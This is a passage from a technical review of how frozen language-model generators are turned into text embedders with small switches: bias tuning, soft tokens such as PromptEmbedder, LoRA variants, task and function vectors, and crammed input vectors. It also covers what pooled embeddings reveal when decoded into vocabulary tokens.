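Before any fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scores 40.8, so tuning only the biases gives about nine-tenths of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Bias tuning is within about 2% of full fine-tuning on these averages. On a separate similarity test, the smaller GPT-Neo scores 3% lower with bias tuning and the larger one scores 1% higher.

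The comparison stops at 1.3 billion parameters because Muennighoff trained only the biases of the larger models. The largest of these still averaged 0.490 on BEIR, a collection of search datasets, against 0.458 for the best previous embedder, a model with 4.8 billion parameters, all of which were trained.

Bias tuning slightly reduced the generators' performance but not BERT's. Muennighoff suggests this is because the generators have fewer biases to tune. BERT has eight bias vectors per layer, GPT-Neo five and GPT-J three, and neither generator has a bias on its attention queries. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021), which introduced bias tuning for BERT, had found that the query biases and those in the middle of the feed-forward network change most during training. The key biases didn't change at all, because a key bias adds the same amount to every attention score and the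 softmax cancels it. On a set of language-understanding tasks, tuning only the feed-forward biases scored 80.0, and adding the query biases raised this to 81.1. Tuning all the biases scored 82.4, about the same as full fine-tuning.

So missing query biases could plausibly lower a generator's score by about a point. The effect they are meant to explain is also about that size, but it isn't consistent. When Muennighoff trained the small GPT-Neo for search, with special brackets to mark queries and documents, bias tuning averaged 0.316 on five datasets and full fine-tuning averaged 0.315.

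Many newer generators have no biases, so the implementation in *PEFT-Bench* (2025), a comparison of small-scale tuning methods, replaces their linear layers with copies that have biases. The method still works the same way, but it adds new vectors to the model instead of adjusting existing ones.

### The same computation, spent differently

A method can reach a good score with very few parameters and still be a poor way to use a training budget. Ziarko, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Repurposing Language Models into Embedding Models*, compared full fine-tuning, bias tuning, LoRA and freezing the early layers at equal computation. They used eight generators from the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and six budgets. If a model has $N$ parameters (not counting the token table) and reads $D$ tokens in training, the cost is roughly

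$$C = 2N_F D + 2N_B D + 2N_U D$$

where $N_F$ parameters take part in the forward pass, $N_B$ in passing gradients back, and $N_U$ receive updates. Full fine-tuning costs $6ND$. Bias tuning makes $N_U$ almost zero, but the gradients still have to travel back through the frozen layers, so it costs about $4ND$. Training a thousandth of the parameters therefore saves a third of the computation, or lets the model read 50% more text for the same budget.

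Even with the extra text, bias tuning did worse than the other methods throughout, and its contrastive loss never fell to 0.4. Missing biases can't be the reason this time, because Pythia models have query biases. LoRA did much better. According to the fitted trends, it outperforms full fine-tuning above about $9 \times 10^{16}$ operations, a small budget that is enough to fully fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model on about 15 million tokens. The best LoRA ranks were usually 32 or 128, and ranks below 8 made training unstable.

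SGPT and this study only appear to conflict, because they measure different things. Muennighoff gave both methods the same limited data, while Ziarko and colleagues drew on 200 million text pairs and let each method use its best model size. Ben-Zaken and colleagues had found a similar reversal with BERT on a question-answering dataset, where bias tuning beat full fine-tuning with few examples but lost with many. The learning rate may also have mattered, since methods that train very few parameters often need a higher rate, and Ziarko and colleagues describe one rule for setting it, a tenth of the peak rate in pretraining. They ran each experiment once.

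### Five soft tokens

Biases are spread across every layer, whereas PromptEmbedder, which Tsai and colleagues published in May 2026, changes only the input. The input consists of the task instruction, five soft tokens, the text and an end marker, in that order. The frozen backbone's final state at the end marker is the embedding. Because the soft tokens come before the text, they can influence the hidden state at every word of it, unlike LLM2Vec-Gen's ten tokens, which come after the text.

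However, a second language model, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, generates the five tokens. It takes the instruction (for example, "Given a question, retrieve passages that answer the question") as input and generates vectors instead of words, as GIRCSE does. A trained matrix then maps the small model's hidden states to the width of the backbone. The contrastive loss trains this matrix and a LoRA adapter on the small model.

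The small model takes only the instruction as input, so its output doesn't depend on the text to be embedded. For a fixed task, such as finding passages that answer questions, a developer can run the small model once, save the five vectors it produces and delete it, leaving only those vectors as the switch.

The table gives averages on MTEB(eng, v2). The second column is for ordinary prompt tuning, which trains 20 soft tokens directly and uses the same ones for every task.

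| Frozen or original backbone | Prompt tuning, 20 tokens | PromptEmbedder, 5 tokens | LoRA, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 | 61.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4 | 63.9 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 65.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4 | 64.9 | 66.6 |

Tsai and colleagues report that PromptEmbedder reaches 96.0% to 99.8% of LoRA's performance. The 99.8% is for Llama-3.2-3B and is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives LoRA a score of 65.2 on that backbone, which would lower the figure to 97.9%. With that score, PromptEmbedder trails LoRA by 0.3 to 2.6 points. They also trained a model with GritLM's recipe on the same data, and it scored 66.9, which is 1.7 points more than PromptEmbedder with Mistral.

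These results are still remarkable for five vectors, given that the plain last states of the first four backbones score between 33 and 36. PromptEmbedder's score levels off at five tokens, and the size of the model that produces them hardly matters. With Mistral as the backbone, replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the score from 65.2 to 65.7.

### Why ordinary prompt tuning falls short

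Prompt tuning scores 1.5 to 10.3 points below PromptEmbedder, even with four times as many tokens. With five tokens each on Llama-3.1-8B, prompt tuning scores 57.4 and PromptEmbedder scores 64.9. Tsai and colleagues attribute the gap to PromptEmbedder's second language model, which can generate different tokens for each task. If that fully explains the gap, one fixed set of vectors can't serve as a general switch.

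Another possibility is that good fixed vectors exist but direct training has trouble finding them. The paper's transfer experiment supports this. Tsai and colleagues adapted soft tokens trained for one backbone to another, presumably by training a single linear map, as they did for PromptEmbedder. A linear map turns 20 fixed vectors into 20 other fixed vectors, so the transferred prompt has no more capacity than one trained directly. Yet 20 tokens transferred from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral scored 64.9, while 20 tokens trained directly on Mistral scored 63.6. In the opposite direction, transferred tokens scored 51.7, compared with 58.4 for direct training.

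Such erratic scores suggest that prompt tuning often settles on vectors that are much worse than the best ones. The score of 64.9 is also 98% of LoRA's score on Mistral, and it was achieved with 20 vectors that are the same for every task. A second language model may therefore be less necessary than it seems, though the transferred tokens had an extra round of training.

Tsai and colleagues also tried P-Tuning v2, which inserts trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input, and found that it consistently failed to converge and gave degenerate embeddings. Under a causal mask, soft tokens at the start of the input produce the same keys and values in each layer whatever text follows. P-Tuning v2 could have copied those keys and values and done at least as well as ordinary prompt tuning, so a lack of capacity can't explain its failure.

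*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts models that read images and text, suggests why soft prompts are hard to train. A LoRA adapter has trainable parameters in every layer, whereas the gradient for a soft prompt must pass through all the frozen layers before it reaches any. This doesn't explain why the layer-wise version failed, since it also has trainable parameters in every layer.

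The case for task-specific tokens is stronger on a benchmark where the same text needs different embeddings under different instructions, for example by topic or location. With Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary prompt tuning scores 36.7 and PromptEmbedder scores 44.4. But LoRA scores 44.5 with one adapter for all the instructions, so a switch doesn't have to vary with the task if the model can read the instruction.

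Prompt tuning has looked better by other measures. *Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning Makes Generalized and Calibrated Neural Text Retrievers* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used it to train 0.1% of a retriever's parameters and found that the retriever generalized to unfamiliar kinds of data better than a fully fine-tuned one. Training fewer parameters leaves less capacity to memorize the training set, which may explain the result.

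### Counting the numbers

In a model of width 4,096, a soft token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so five soft tokens have 20,480 parameters. A rank-32 LoRA adapter on one square matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 parameters, almost 13 times as many, and an adapter normally covers many matrices.

| Trained addition | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Five soft tokens, width 4,096 | 20,480 |
| Twenty soft tokens, width 4,096 | 81,920 |
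| Rank-32 adapter, one square matrix | 262,144 |
| All the biases in GPT-J | 692,000 |
| Rank-1 adapter, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 million |
| Rank-32 adapter, LLaMA-2-7B | 16.8 million |
| Rank-32 adapter, Qwen2.5-7B | 81 million |

The LLaMA-2 figure, from *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), is exactly 64 times 262,144, which is consistent with an adapter on two square matrices in each of 32 layers. The Qwen figures, from *How Low Can You Go* (2026), are higher because that adapter covers more matrices. Rank alone is therefore a poor guide to an adapter's size. In *Succeeding at Scale* (2026), which adapts existing retrievers, a rank-8 adapter on a 4-billion-parameter model has 16.5 million parameters, about as many as the rank-32 adapter on LLaMA-2.

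At 16 bits per number, five soft tokens take 41 kilobytes. Even a separate set for each of the 41 tasks in MTEB(eng, v2) would total 840,000 numbers, a twentieth as many as in the LLaMA-2 adapter.

These are counts of the parameters a program must store to switch, and the number trained can be far higher. PromptEmbedder stores 20,480 numbers for a task on Mistral, but it also trains a matrix of over 4 million parameters that maps the small model's states to the backbone, plus an adapter on the small model. LLM2Vec-Gen's ten tokens are a tiny part of its 13 million trained parameters, and it must keep the rest because its projections act on the states of each new text. For SGPT, the two counts are equal. Muennighoff puts the extra storage for GPT-J at 22 MB next to a 22.5 GB model, although 692,000 numbers at 32 bits each should need less than 3 MB.

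The amount of training data varies widely and is a separate question from the number of parameters. Tsai and colleagues used 200,000 labelled examples with hard negatives, and note that Qwen3-Embedding needed more than 150 million examples. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) used 1.5 to 2 million to train a LoRA embedder from Mistral 7B, which took about 16 hours on eight H100 GPUs for the larger set. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) combined a prompt with LoRA and, after less than an hour of training on synthetic pairs on one GPU, beat a dedicated embedder on English clustering, though clustering is only one use of embeddings.

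A switch with few parameters can still take a long time to train. Tsai and colleagues report that an epoch of PromptEmbedder training takes 18 hours on one consumer GPU, against 66 for LoRA. The 18 hours cover only the transfer to a new backbone, not the earlier run that trained the small model. They attribute their memory savings to sending no gradients through the backbone, but this can't be right, because gradients must pass through the backbone to reach the soft tokens. By the formula Ziarko and colleagues use to estimate compute, soft tokens and LoRA should need about the same computation per token of backbone input.

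### Rank one and single vectors

If five vectors are enough, a rank-1 adapter or one fixed vector might also be enough. No published work seems to have tested either for turning a generator into an embedder, and the closest results are mixed.

The LoRA embedder in *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) still performs well when its rank drops from 64 to 32 or 16. *How Relevance Emerges* (2025) finds that ranks 1, 2, 8 and 32 perform alike on MS MARCO. However, it trains a reranker, which reads a query and a document together and outputs one relevance score. This is probably easier than embedding, which must place every text sensibly relative to all the others. Ziarko and colleagues' runs were also unstable below rank 8, though a different learning rate might have fixed them. BehnamGhader and colleagues come closest to switching with a single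 vector. Their score on ten tasks stayed between 66.1 and 68.5 as they varied the number of added tokens, but every version also used trained projections.

Another method needs no training. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) runs each sentence through the model twice, once with an ordinary embedding prompt and once with an auxiliary prompt meant to draw out non-essential information. It then steers the ordinary run using the difference between the two sets of attention values at the last token. This improves the embedding, but the steering vector is different for every sentence, so the result doesn't show that one fixed vector would work.

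The smallest parameter counts come from work on reasoning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which builds its weight changes from fixed random matrices and trains only the coefficients that combine them. If all the adapted matrices share the same coefficients, a single trained number can change every one of them. No comparable result exists for embeddings, and reasoning may be an easier case, since a generator already has the output format and only needs to use it better.

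All the embedding methods here can leave generation intact, because a program can drop the soft tokens, stop the steering, restore the old biases or turn off the adapter. With an adapter, the program must also restore the causal mask and the original unembedding matrix if training changed them, as Georgiou found. *Glance* (2026) uses a 9-billion-parameter backbone for chat with its adapters off, and for reranking documents or making other decisions with one on. Each adapter takes 0.08 GiB, compared with 14.78 GiB for the backbone.

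Embedding and generation can't always share a forward pass, even when the weights are unchanged. PromptEmbedder's soft tokens alter the states of all the text that follows, so getting the original generator's answer requires processing the text again without them. LLM2Vec-Gen and ULME avoid this reprocessing by placing their tokens after the text.

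## How a small change could redirect the computation

Tsai and colleagues turned a frozen generator into a decent embedder by adding only five soft tokens in front of the text. Five vectors can't do much computation themselves, so they presumably redirect computation the model already performs. Some explanations of how this could work are better established than others. The transformer's equations determine what a constant shift or an appended token can do, and experiments show that one internal vector can select which task a generator carries out. It is a conjecture that such a vector also switches a model from generating to embedding.

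### Adding the same vector to every state

Suppose a program adds a fixed vector $c$ to the final hidden state of every text. The score of token $y$ becomes

$$(h + c)\cdot u_y = h \cdot u_y + c \cdot u_y$$

The last term doesn't depend on the text, so each token's score moves by its own fixed amount. The program can undo the change exactly by subtracting that amount from each score. Cosines can change much more, because $c$ affects both the dot product and the lengths of the vectors.

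In the three-number example, the states were (10, 2, 0) for the first pet text, (10, 0, 2) for the finance text and (10, 6, 0) for the second pet text. Setting the first coordinate to zero means adding (-10, 0, 0) to each.

| Vector added | Cosine, pet and finance | Cosine, the two pet texts | Change in scores for "the", "cat", "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (-10, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | -10, 0, 0 |
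| (-10, -5/3, -5/3) | -0.38 | 0.54 | -10, -10, -10 |

After the first coordinate is removed, the most likely next token is still "cat" for the pet texts and "tax" for the finance text. But the probability of "the" drops from 12% to almost nothing for the first two texts, and the generator would need that probability restored. The shift in the last row leaves every probability unchanged, because it lowers all three scores by the same amount and the softmax cancels the change. It still changes the cosines, which now rank the second pet text above the finance text, as a search engine should.

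In a real model with a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, usually no direction lowers all the scores equally, so a shift can only approximately preserve the probabilities unless the program corrects the scores. Most models also rescale the state before applying the unembedding matrix, so the algebra is exact only for a shift made after the rescaling.

A constant shift also can't add information. The difference between two shifted states is $(h + c) - (g + c) = h - g$, so the distance between any two texts stays the same, and texts with identical states still can't be separated. A probe can absorb the shift in its constant term. If the switch were only a constant shift, it would help retrieval by cosine a great deal and classification hardly at all. That fits the uneven scores of generators that haven't been trained for embedding, and there is evidence that trained embedders do change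 a dominant direction.

Bias tuning, as in SGPT, is the closest practical method. The last bias in the last layer adds a constant directly to every final state. Biases in earlier layers are harder to analyse because later layers process their effects together with the text.

### A token after the text

An appended token works differently. Under causal attention, it can't change any state that comes before it. The proof goes layer by layer, for a text of $n$ tokens:

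1. The starting vectors of tokens 1 to $n$ come from a table, so they are the same with or without token $n+1$.
2. Suppose the states at positions 1 to $n$ are still the same after some layer. Each query, key and value in the next layer depends on only one of these states, so those are the same too.
3. The attention sum at position $i$ covers only positions up to $i$, which never include $n+1$. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. The states after this layer are therefore also the same, and the argument repeats for the next one.

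The new token has its own query, which determines how much it takes from each stored value:

$$a_{n+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w_{n+1,j}\, v_j$$

The generator computes the values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ whether or not a token is appended. An appended token can change the attention weights but not the values, so it cannot recover any detail of the text that is missing from the stored keys and values.

The new position can still combine information from the text in many ways. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the position takes 1,024 separate weighted averages of the text. Its starting vector directly sets its queries in the first layer and indirectly influences those in later layers, which also depend on the information attention has added at that position in earlier layers.

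Once the program has the embedding, it can discard the token's keys and values and generate text as if the token had never been there. If the token stays in the sequence, as ULME's slots do, later tokens can attend to it, and the answer may change.

### Switches that rewrite the text's states

A token placed *before* the text breaks the third step of the proof, because every later position can now attend to it. An adapter breaks the second step, because the same state now produces a different query, key or value. A bidirectional mask adds later positions to the attention sum. This changes even the final position, which could already attend to the whole text, because from the second layer on it attends to states that have changed.

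| Switch | Example | Which of the text's states change | Do the generator's stored keys and values survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added after the last layer | the example above | final states only | yes |
| Tokens after the text | LLM2Vec-Gen | none | yes |
| Adapter that starts after the text | activated LoRA | none | yes |
| Vector added in one layer at the last position | task vectors | the last position's, from that layer on | yes, except there |
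| Tokens before the text | PromptEmbedder | all | no |
| Retrained biases in every layer | SGPT | all | no |
| Adapter on the whole text | Hydra | all | no |
| Bidirectional mask | GritLM | all | no |

If the answer is no, reuse is no longer exact, but this isn't always harmful. GritLM's answers were worse when it reused question states but slightly better when it reused document states.

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, designed an adapter that keeps the stored keys and values usable. The adapted weights apply only from a short trigger sequence at position $t$ onwards. For the keys,

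$$k_j = \begin{cases} W_K h_j & j < t \\ (W_K + \Delta_K)\, h_j & j \ge t \end{cases}$$

and the queries and values follow the same rule. An induction over layers like the one above proves that everything before the trigger matches the original model exactly.

The savings grow with the length of the text. For a 4,000-token text followed by ten new tokens, each attention head makes about 40,000 query-key comparisons if the model processes only the new tokens, and about 8 million if it processes everything again. In Greenewald and colleagues' timing tests, where the adapter judged an answer the base model had just written, it was 2 to 7 times as fast as ordinary LoRA with 250-token prompts and more than 20 times as fast for most models with the longest prompts.

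They also compared the accuracy of ordinary and activated LoRA on seven fine-tuning tasks with four models. The median difference was zero and the mean was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary LoRA, but individual results varied widely. On rewriting Hindi sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary LoRA scored 86% and activated LoRA 35%. On cause-and-effect questions with Mistral 7B, ordinary LoRA scored 61% and activated LoRA 79%. Neither method was consistently better, but this does not show that they are equally good.

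Activated adapters sometimes needed a higher rank than ordinary ones, though never above 32. Greenewald and colleagues suggest this is because an ordinary adapter can change the keys of relevant words so that later queries match them easily, while an activated adapter has to match those words through its queries alone. They don't test this intuition.

An appended soft token has the same limitation. This doesn't seem to matter much for embedding, at least when the model is trained to imitate a teacher, since LLM2Vec-Gen barely improved when a LoRA adapter could also change the backbone.

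An instruction's position determines whether a model can reuse its processing of a text. GritLM puts the instruction before the text, so it must process the text again for each new purpose. With causal attention, an instruction after the text would leave the text's states unchanged, so a program could store those states and embed the text for several purposes with little extra computation.

### One vector that selects a task

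If a prompt contains "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a good generator continues with "Yellow". It has picked up the task from two examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the examples take effect through a single hidden state:

1. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and saved the state at the last arrow after a middle layer.
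2. They ran it again on "Corn →", with no examples.
3. At the same layer, they replaced the arrow's state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

The saved state can't contain the answer for corn, because the first run never included corn. Across 18 simple tasks, seven models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy with this procedure that they reached with examples. Without examples or patching, they reached only 10% to 20%.

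Hendel and colleagues also gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed how to return the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, the model returned the first item 78% of the time. It gave the "-ing" form of a verb 95% of the time when the vector was for that form and the examples showed the past tense. The later layers therefore rely mostly on the vector, even when the examples are still available.

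Replacing a whole hidden state doesn't show which part of it matters. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to individual attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear. Then they replaced one head's output $a$ with $\bar a$, its average over intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

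$$\text{effect}(a) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

In GPT-J, they took the 10 heads with the largest average effect, out of 448, and added up their average outputs for each task. This sum is the task's function vector. In Llama 2 70B they used 100 heads out of 5,120. Adding the vector to the last position, about a third of the way through the layers, gave these average accuracies on six tasks:

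| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These numbers cover only queries that the model gets right with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completes "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the word's opposite 0.3% of the time on its own and 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector.

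Adding the vector in a late layer has much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers further computation rather than simply adding the answer. The constant-shift algebra supports this, because a fixed vector added at the very end raises the scores of the same tokens for every query. It therefore can't turn "hot" into "cold" and "big" into "small" unless "cold" and "small" already score well.

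Combining function vectors also works only sometimes. A vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", built from vectors for three simpler tasks, scored 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-J given ten examples. A vector built the same way for translating the last word into French scored 6%, compared with 45% with examples.

### What these vectors leave out

One vector has less capacity than a set of examples. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the real ones. In a simplified transformer, a single example can produce only a rank-one mapping, which sends every input onto the same line through the origin. If such a mapping sends $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ to $x$, both lie on that line, so $y$ must equal $x$ or $-x$.

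Two-way tasks should therefore fail, and the clearest one, swapping the case of letters ("a" to "A", "B" to "b"), does. Llama 7B does this perfectly with examples but scores 55% with a task vector, about what it would get by guessing the case, although vectors for either direction alone score at least 91%. Antonyms, which come close to the $y = -x$ exception, still work fairly well, scoring 73% with a task vector and 83% with examples. Translation in both directions also fails, but this is weaker evidence because the models often struggle with it even with examples. Inserting several vectors helps only a little.

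Trained vectors work much better than extracted ones. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) froze Llama 3.1 8B and trained one vector per task to add at the last position in the middle layer. The trained vectors averaged 83.5% on seven tasks, while both kinds of extracted vector scored below 38% at that layer. Results from extracted vectors therefore understate what adding 4,096 numbers can do. Similarly, in prompt tuning for embeddings, the method of finding the vectors mattered about as much as the number of vectors.

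Yang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that something like the constant shift happens inside a real generator. They fitted a single matrix, used for every movie review, that maps an injected vector to the resulting change in the final state. From this matrix they built a substitute vector meant to raise the scores of both possible answers, "positive" and "negative". In most layers it worked as well as the trained vector. Raising both scores doesn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones, so that distinction must come from the review's own states. The vector mainly makes the model answer with one of the two labels.

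This also explains why the vectors transfer badly. A vector trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another scored 46% on a second dataset that used the same answer words, but between 0% and 1.3% on five tasks that used different answer words. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that recognize which task the examples show from heads that learn how inputs map to answers. In most models, the recognition heads make much better task vectors, but the learning heads do better when the model has to write a whole review.

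Function vectors depend partly on the format of the prompt. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors still worked with 20 other prompt templates, though somewhat less well. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested a bigger change, from open-ended questions to multiple choice, and found that the two formats gave nearly perpendicular function vectors for the same relation, such as "opposite of".

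They also looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, whatever the format. In four models with up to 72 billion parameters, at most 4 of the top 20 heads by this measure were also in the top 20 by effect on the answer. Summing the outputs of the format-independent heads gives a "concept vector", which steers the model less strongly but more consistently than a function vector. When Llama 3.1 70B had to complete "salty →", a function vector taken from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket (by 53 points), while the concept vector from the same prompts mostly raised that of "sweet" (by 35).

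This is suggestive for embeddings, because similar outputs for inputs with the same meaning are close to what a contrastive loss rewards. The heads that would make good embeddings may differ from those that determine the next word. But Opiełka and colleagues tested only seven relations between words, which is far from representing the content of whole documents.

The heads that affect the answer don't all push it in the same direction. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three small Pythia models on artificial tasks where a hidden rule labels pairs of numbers A or B. Some heads, the "writers", support the correct label, and others, the "cancellers", suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the model's preference for the correct label by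 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both had almost no effect. A small total effect can therefore hide two large opposing ones, though the models were barely better than chance at some of these tasks.

### How much text one vector can make a model reproduce

Task vectors select something the model can already do, but a trained input vector can carry far more specific instructions. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per text, placed in front of a frozen model, until the model predicted that text. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector was enough to make the model predict a text of up to 1,568 tokens.

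A vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can't specify more than

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per number, that is about 3,860 tokens. The maximum fell to 792 tokens for random words, which the model can't guess from context. Measured as the reduction in the model's uncertainty, though, the capacity was similar for random words and novels, at about 4,500 to 4,900 bits. The vector seems to supply mainly what the model couldn't have predicted.

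The headline figure comes from a lenient test. Kuratov and colleagues accepted 99% accuracy and gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each step. When Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own output in *Progressive Cramming*, average accuracy on 1,568-token texts fell to about 40%, because the few errors tend to come in the first two tokens and disrupt everything after them. When they added target tokens one at a time and required perfect reproduction at every stage, a single vector still held 1,438 tokens on average.

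These vectors disrupt the model's other abilities. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation, Llama 3.1 8B's score drops from 61.9% to about 41% when a crammed vector is placed in front, even though the original text is still in the prompt. Tarasov and colleagues then blocked attention to the vector in selected layers. Blocking it in the first few layers brought HellaSwag back to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the crammed text. Blocking it only in late layers changed little, although the vector receives the most attention there. A vector in front of the text can therefore redirect a model mainly through its early layers, and attention weights are a poor guide to which layers matter.

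*Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) shows that frozen models can produce a whole text in one forward pass when the input is one trained vector followed by many copies of another. With Llama 3.1 8B, two vectors were enough to produce up to 724 tokens of ordinary prose. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, copies of a single vector failed even on two-token texts.

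One of the two vectors can be shared across 256 different texts with almost no loss, if one keeps the best of ten training runs for each text. Mezentsev and Oseledets compare the shared first vector to an instruction for decoding what follows. Generators aren't trained to write hundreds of tokens at once, so making a frozen model do this is closer to switching it into a new mode than using task vectors is. But the shared vector was fitted to those 256 texts, while an embedding switch has to work on texts outside its training data.

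A few thousand trained numbers can switch a model between embedding and generation, but Cramming weakens the argument that the two must therefore lie close together. It shows that one vector can make the same kind of model recite an arbitrary text, so the number of parameters alone doesn't show how far the model's behaviour has moved. Switches such as PromptEmbedder's also work on new texts, which is better evidence of closeness because memorizing the training pairs wouldn't achieve that.

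### A test for generation against embedding

All the evidence in the last three sections uses the unembedding matrix, and a vector counts as successful if the model outputs the right token. An embedding instead has to be close to the embeddings of some texts and far from those of others, and there is no obvious reason why a vector that pushes the model towards a set of answer words would improve those distances. Switching between antonyms and translations is therefore a smaller change than switching between prediction and embedding.

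The one-word prompt may link generation and embedding. Summing up a text in one word is an ordinary generation task, so it may well have a function vector, and the state that produces the summary also makes a decent embedding. If adding that function vector to the last state of a text without the prompt gave most of PromptEOL's improvement, selecting a generation task would be enough to get at least a mediocre embedder.

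A fuller test would use a model that embeds and generates with the same weights and the same causal mask, and takes both outputs from the last position. PromptEmbedder's frozen backbone fits this description. GritLM normally doesn't, because its mask and pooling change too. The test could go as follows:

1. Run several thousand texts with and without the soft tokens, and save the last position's state after every layer.
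2. For each layer, average the difference between the two states over all the texts. This cancels most of what is specific to any one text and leaves a single vector.
3. Run new texts without the soft tokens, add the vector at that layer, let the later layers finish, and measure how well the final states retrieve documents.
4. Run the new texts with the soft tokens, subtract the vector, and check whether the next-token probabilities return to those of the plain model.

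The most important control is to compare a vector added in a middle layer with the best constant added after the last layer. As in the toy example, a constant added after the last layer can improve cosine similarities without redirecting any computation, so if the middle-layer vector does no better, it has only moved the states to a better position. A random vector of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes the scores. The vector should also be derived from one kind of text and instruction and tested on another, as in Opiełka and colleagues' cross-format tests. Following Wang, researchers would then patch supporting and opposing heads separately, in case their effects cancel.

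If the vector worked both ways and beat the control, one internal direction would be enough to choose between the two uses. If it failed, the soft tokens might be working through the states of the text's own words, which a patch at the last position can't change. The next step would be to patch every position, starting with the early layers, where Tarasov and colleagues found that crammed vectors have their effect.

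## What embeddings show when decoded into words

Embedders don't use the unembedding matrix, but a pooled embedding has as many numbers as a single hidden state, so anyone can multiply it by the matrix and list the tokens that score highest. This applies the logit lens to a whole text. Nie and colleagues did this for eight embedders, using the matrix from each one's original generator. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the top tokens include "disease", but also "birds" and "suscept", which aren't in the question.

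The eight embedders cover most of the methods in the earlier sections: two SGPT models, OPT and LLaMA with the one-word prompt, the same two with contrastive training on top, GritLM, and LLM2Vec. The contrast with the raw generators is easiest to see in an example. One test sentence explains that the games company Ubisoft picked a composer because it wanted music with Persian elements. These are some of the top ten tokens:

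| Model | Decoded tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, no embedding training | "in", "the", a comma, "to" |
| SGPT, trained on sentence pairs | "Persian", "music", "musical", "Iranian" |
| SGPT, trained for search | "Ubisoft", "music", "soundtrack", "Persian" |

To check the pattern on 10,000 Wikipedia texts, Nie and colleagues used three measures. Write $T_i$ for the set of distinct tokens in text $i$, $K_i$ for the size of that set, and $\hat T_i$ for the top $K_i$ decoded tokens. Hit@10 is the share of texts with at least one of their own tokens in the decoded top ten. The other two are the local and global alignment rates:

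$$\text{LAR} = \text{average of } \frac{|\hat T_i \cap T_i|}{K_i}, \qquad \text{GAR} = \frac{|\bigcup_i (\hat T_i \cap T_i)|}{|\bigcup_i T_i|}$$

Hit@10 is high for almost all the models, including the raw generators, because a vector that always decodes to "the" scores a hit on every text containing "the". The global rate avoids this problem by counting "the" only once across the whole collection, and every embedder has a higher global rate than its raw generator. Adding contrastive training to the one-word prompt raised the global rate and lowered the local one, so the vectors matched fewer of each text's own tokens but a wider range of tokens overall. With LLM2Vec, the words corresponding to the top five tokens are mostly nouns, proper nouns and adjectives.

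### What instructions and training data change

Decoding also shows how an instruction changes an embedding. Nie and colleagues gave LLM2Vec three sentences: (A) someone really enjoyed last night's movie, (B) someone didn't enjoy it at all, and (C) someone had a great time watching a film this afternoon. Without an instruction, all three decode mainly to words like "movie" and "cinema". With an instruction to classify the emotion, A and C decode to "joy" and "happiness", and B decodes to "sad" and "disappointment".

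| | Similarity of A and B | Similarity of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.821 | 0.718 |
| Emotion instruction | 0.814 | 0.829 |

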